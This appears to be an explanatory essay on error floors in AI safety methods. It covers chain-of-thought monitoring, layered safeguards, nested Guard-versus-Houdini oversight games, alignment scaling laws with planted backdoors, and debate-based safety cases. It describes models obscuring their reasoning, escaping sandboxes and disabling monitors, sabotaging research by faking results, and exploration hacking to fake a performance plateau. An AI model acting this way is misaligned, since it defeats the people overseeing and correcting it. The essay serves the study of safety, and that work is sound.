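| Automated red-teaming | OpenAI | The strength and variety of attacks to train against |
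| Debate | Google DeepMind | The accuracy of a weaker judge's verdicts |
| Automated alignment research | OpenAI | How quickly researchers find better methods |

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains why the company's main bet has been on monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. If a model becomes more capable by reasoning for longer, monitors should be able to see the source of that extra capability.

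Yet OpenAI's evaluations indicate that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. As models get larger, this method's error may therefore rise instead of levelling off at a floor.

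Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough relative to intelligence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, similarly describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but evhub remains very worried about future ones.

Pachocki doesn't give a failure rate at which any of these methods would be good enough. Without such a number, nobody can tell whether a particular error floor would make the plan fail.

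### When a floor matters

The hypothetical technique from earlier fails 5% of the time today, with a floor of 2% and an exponent of 0.3. The table shows how much more compute it would need to reach various target failure rates, compared with a technique that has no floor.

| Target failure rate | Floor of 2% | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 times | 5.5 times |
| 2.5% | 390 times | 10 times |
| 2.1% | 84,000 times | 18 times |
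| 1% | Impossible | 210 times |

The floor rules out a target of 1% and makes a target of 2.1% unaffordable for most developers, so a plan can fail before the error reaches the floor.

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes a day and 1% of them are bad. If tests and reviewers catch and undo those ten changes, a 1% floor only creates extra work. If every mistake were irreversible, the agent would have a 63% chance of making at least one in its first 100 changes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 changes would require an error rate of about one in a million.

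An average error rate is also a poor measure of safety when someone is looking for the errors. If a guard checks all but one of a building's 100 doors, a burglar who picks a door at random has a 1% chance of getting in. A burglar who knows the guard's habits gets in every time, so the worst-case error rate is 100% even though the average is 1%.

The searcher could be a human attacker or the AI system itself. If it can keep trying, it can find a weakness without first being told where to look. Training against a reward model is also a search for the reward model's mistakes. GPT-Red's attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time, which is an average of this kind.

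### Combining safeguards

If one safeguard has a floor, a developer can add others. Three independent safeguards that each miss 5% of dangerous actions together miss only 0.0125%. But if 1% of dangerous actions get past all three for the same reason, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, even though each safeguard still misses 5% overall.

| Number of safeguards | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared blind spot of 1% |
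|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

The blind spot sets an error floor that adding more safeguards doesn't lower. Scaling up each safeguard doesn't lower it either, unless doing so shrinks the blind spot.

Developers can test for overlap by counting how often two safeguards miss the same case. In 10,000 dangerous test cases, two independent safeguards would both miss about 25, while two with the shared blind spot would both miss about 116. That difference is easy to detect, but only if the test includes cases from the blind spot. If nobody has thought of that kind of attack, the test will probably omit it, and the safeguards may look independent.

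Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share mistakes. For example, a monitor can misinterpret a model's reasoning, but that mistake doesn't affect a sandbox, which cuts the model off from other computers. Several monitors built from similar language models would probably add less protection, just as four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining different methods. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. This should work better than repeating one method, but a single ability could still defeat several protections at once. A model that is very good at hacking might escape the sandbox and disable the monitor, and Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at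 breaking into and out of computer systems.

### Chains of overseers

Extra safeguards help when a dangerous action has to get past all of them, but adding steps that must all succeed makes failure more likely. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. An error floor of 1% per step would limit the sequence's success rate to about 90%.

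This matters for proposals in which people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. If their Elo ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

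p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

Each model gets separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues relate these to the model's general capability g, for which they use its Chatbot Arena rating. Their formula has two plateaus:

- When g is below a threshold g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and its rating in the game stays flat.
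- Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, its rating rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, so its rating stays flat again.

Two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, and more intelligence would not help either one win. The team tested the formula on a counting game in which players add between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. When models wrote programs to play it, both plateaus appeared.

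Upper plateaus can create an error floor, because once Guards and Houdinis have both reached theirs, more general capability no longer changes how often Houdinis win. Houdinis still win 9% of the time if the Guards' plateau is 400 points higher, and 1% of the time if it is 800 points higher.

#### The four games

The team then had models play four games that resemble oversight. The last column gives the estimated success rate of a chain that starts with a Guard and ends with a Houdini rated 400 points higher in general capability.

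| Game | What the Guard does | How ratings changed with general capability | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both rose, Guards' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Guards' rose, Houdinis' stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Both rose, Houdinis' faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards' rose, Houdinis' stayed roughly flat | 9.4% |

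The debate trend is the most encouraging, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage. But on one of the four question sets, judges' ratings were also mostly flat as their capability increased. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

#### How the chain works

To estimate a chain's success rate, the team divided the capability gap into n equal steps. The starting Guard plays a Houdini one step stronger. A Guard at that higher level then plays a Houdini another step stronger, and so on. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every game, so its success rate is the product of the Guard's win rates in each game. The team chose the n between 1 and 20 that gave the highest success rate.

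Suppose a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 400 points, and both ratings rise point for point with general capability. Across a 400-point capability gap, oversight succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two, 56% in three and 52% in four. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that it could lose. Even with very small steps, the Guard loses about 9% of the time at each one, because that is its failure rate against an equal, so the error floor in a single step limits the whole chain.

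The risk of failure also adds up if developers repeat the process. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of permanent failure and developers make one attempt a month, the half life is just under six years.

#### How much the estimates show

The success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines. Nobody ran a complete chain, and the calculation assumes that ratings never plateau. The models tested had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the 400-point gap is larger than any gap between them. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, well behind today's models.

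The debate chain's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It can't be compared directly with the much lower results for the other three games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The Houdinis were told to deceive and hadn't learned to in training, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in reality. The calculation treats steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make later ones more or less likely. The results show that adding more overseers can't make up for a high failure rate at each step, but they don't show that real chains would fail 90% of the time.

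### Whether corrections keep pace with models

A safety plan could also fail because problems become more expensive to correct as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this separately for each kind of problem. The effort B needed to bring a model of size N down to a fixed failure rate is

B = a·N^α

If the budget for corrections grows in proportion to N, the exponent α shows whether it will be enough. Corrections take a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and a constant share when α is 1. When α is above 1, they take a growing share, which Canale calls alignment debt.

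#### The toy model

Canale starts with a toy model, using invented numbers, in which every correction permanently uses up some of a model's capacity. The type of corrected failure with the largest exponent eventually accounts for most of the capacity used, even if it is rare at first.

Suppose common failures take up 9% of a small model's budget and grow with an exponent of 0.5, while rare ones take up 1% and grow with an exponent of 1.2. As the model grows a hundredfold, the total share falls from 10% to 3.4%. It then rises, returning to 10% when the model is 100,000 times its original size. A developer who tested only the smaller models would conclude that the problem was getting easier.

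In the toy model, undetected failures lead to no correction work, so the measured safety record can stay perfect while hidden failures accumulate. Both results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real models.

#### The measurements

Canale also published analysis plans and then made two sets of measurements. The first came from reanalysing public data on classifiers trained to resist attacks, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The second came from fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, mostly from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the exponents for training compute, with intervals adjusted for testing several problems at once.

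| Problem | Target rate | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 10% | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
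| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

The first three rows are encouraging for plans that rely on scaling, but the trend may not continue. Among the Qwen models, the amount of training needed to correct false answers and risky preferences rose faster at larger sizes, and by 72 billion parameters it may have been growing as fast as model size. The result for false answers also depends heavily on the models' starting rates. The largest model gave false answers 12% of the time before any correction, so it was already close to the target. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

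The backdoor results are more worrying. Canale trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size with 128 to 256 examples, but without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of five sizes. The figures in the table also leave out the work of finding failures, which may be the hardest part when the behaviour is hidden.

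A low exponent doesn't imply a low floor either, because a finite amount of compute can reach a target only if the target lies above the floor. When developers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, no model of any size got the stronger attack's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Reaching 10% with little compute is likewise weak evidence that a method could reach 0.1%. Canale makes no claim about whether alignment is keeping pace in today's most capable models.

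### Where a floor enters a safety case

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a possible one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

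The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has worked, so both debaters are playing close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers at most a share ε′ of the time.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because developers keep retraining the agent.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

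A floor enters at the second claim, because debate training can't justify a value of ε′ below its own floor. It then affects the expected harm. If h is the most harm that one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, the total harm over T decisions is at most about h·k·√T + h·ε′·T, leaving out constant factors. Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision:

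h·k/√T + h·ε′

This has the same shape as a scaling law with a floor. Retraining shrinks the first term as the agent is used more, but it doesn't change the second. A developer can lower the second term only by reducing the agent's errors or limiting the harm one error can do.

The fourth claim is about how many bad actions an error rate produces. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and on average 1% of them, or ten, are bad. If sabotage required 30 bad actions, the chance of that many in one run would be less than one in a million, but if it required only five, the chance would be 97%.

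These figures assume that errors are independent. An agent that could choose when to make its mistakes could average a 1% error rate over 100 runs and still use one entire run for sabotage. Retraining during use and resetting the data centre are supposed to prevent this.

#### What could raise the floor

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out during training, but not consistent ones. Before accepting a paper, the developer would run several debates about it and require the paper to pass all of them. This catches random errors, but a false claim that appeals to a bias in the judges could pass every time. Obfuscated arguments could also raise the error, unless the debate protocol prevents them.

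The agent could even create an apparent floor on purpose through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Its performance would level off, and developers might conclude that the method had reached its limit. Buhl and colleagues consider this a major gap in their argument because nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques and works only where it takes many mistakes to cause serious harm. When a few mistakes could be disastrous, retraining comes too late. In those cases, debating many possible actions before the agent takes any of them could reduce the risk but would not eliminate it.

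*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including the tradition Buhl and colleagues work in, for departing from established practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to work out how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, and the paper finds that AI researchers rarely do this enough. This matters for error floors because the same ε can be harmless in one use and disastrous in another. Buhl and colleagues do tie their argument to a specific use, but anyone making a real case would need to reconsider the claim whenever that use changed.

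### How developers could respond

The most direct response to a floor is to change the method. The reward models, for example, improved with better-checked comparisons after more forum votes had stopped helping. But nobody knows the new method's floor in advance, so a developer has to measure its error again at several scales, and a plan with a fixed deadline may not allow time for that.

Restricting a system to correctable tasks works even if nobody finds a better method. But some tasks are less correctable than they seem. A false result in safety research does no harm at first, but it could later lead a company to release a dangerous model. The restriction also rules out some of the most valuable uses, so developers would face commercial pressure to relax it.

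Developers could also make further scaling conditional on measured error. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, so it could strengthen its research environments and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Pachocki wants governments or outside auditors to enforce such conditions across the industry.

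This approach would stop a developer from assuming that the next increase in scale will fix the remaining errors, but it needs measurements that are hard to get. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A model that recognises tests could also behave better during them. Evidence from smaller models can be too optimistic as well, as Canale's toy model shows.

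### Whether automated research could lower the floors

Supporters of scaling can reply that each error floor is specific to a method, and that compute can also be used to find better methods. If AI systems become good researchers, more compute would allow more alignment research, which could lower floors that more compute can't lower directly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a path in which people use AI labour to make the next generation of AI systems safe.

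OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. Pachocki adds that progress on alignment has often depended on general AI progress; for example, monitoring a model's reasoning became possible only after models learned to reason in writing.

The reply is strong where people can check the results. If an automated researcher proposes a new way to train reward models, developers can test it against the old one on fresh human judgements. The test is informative even if the researcher isn't trustworthy, as long as the researcher can't tamper with it.

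The case for relying on automated research to lower error floors is weaker where nobody has the true answers. To know whether a new oversight method works on problems that people can't solve, developers would have to trust the automated researcher or check its work with an existing oversight method. If they used an existing method, its error floor would limit how well they could judge the new one. More research also wouldn't remove the part of a floor that comes from missing human judgements, because researchers can't learn what people want without asking them, though it might find ways to use each judgement better.

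Automated research also depends on people. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. These limits may disappear as agents improve, but developers would still need a way to judge alignment research they can't check themselves.
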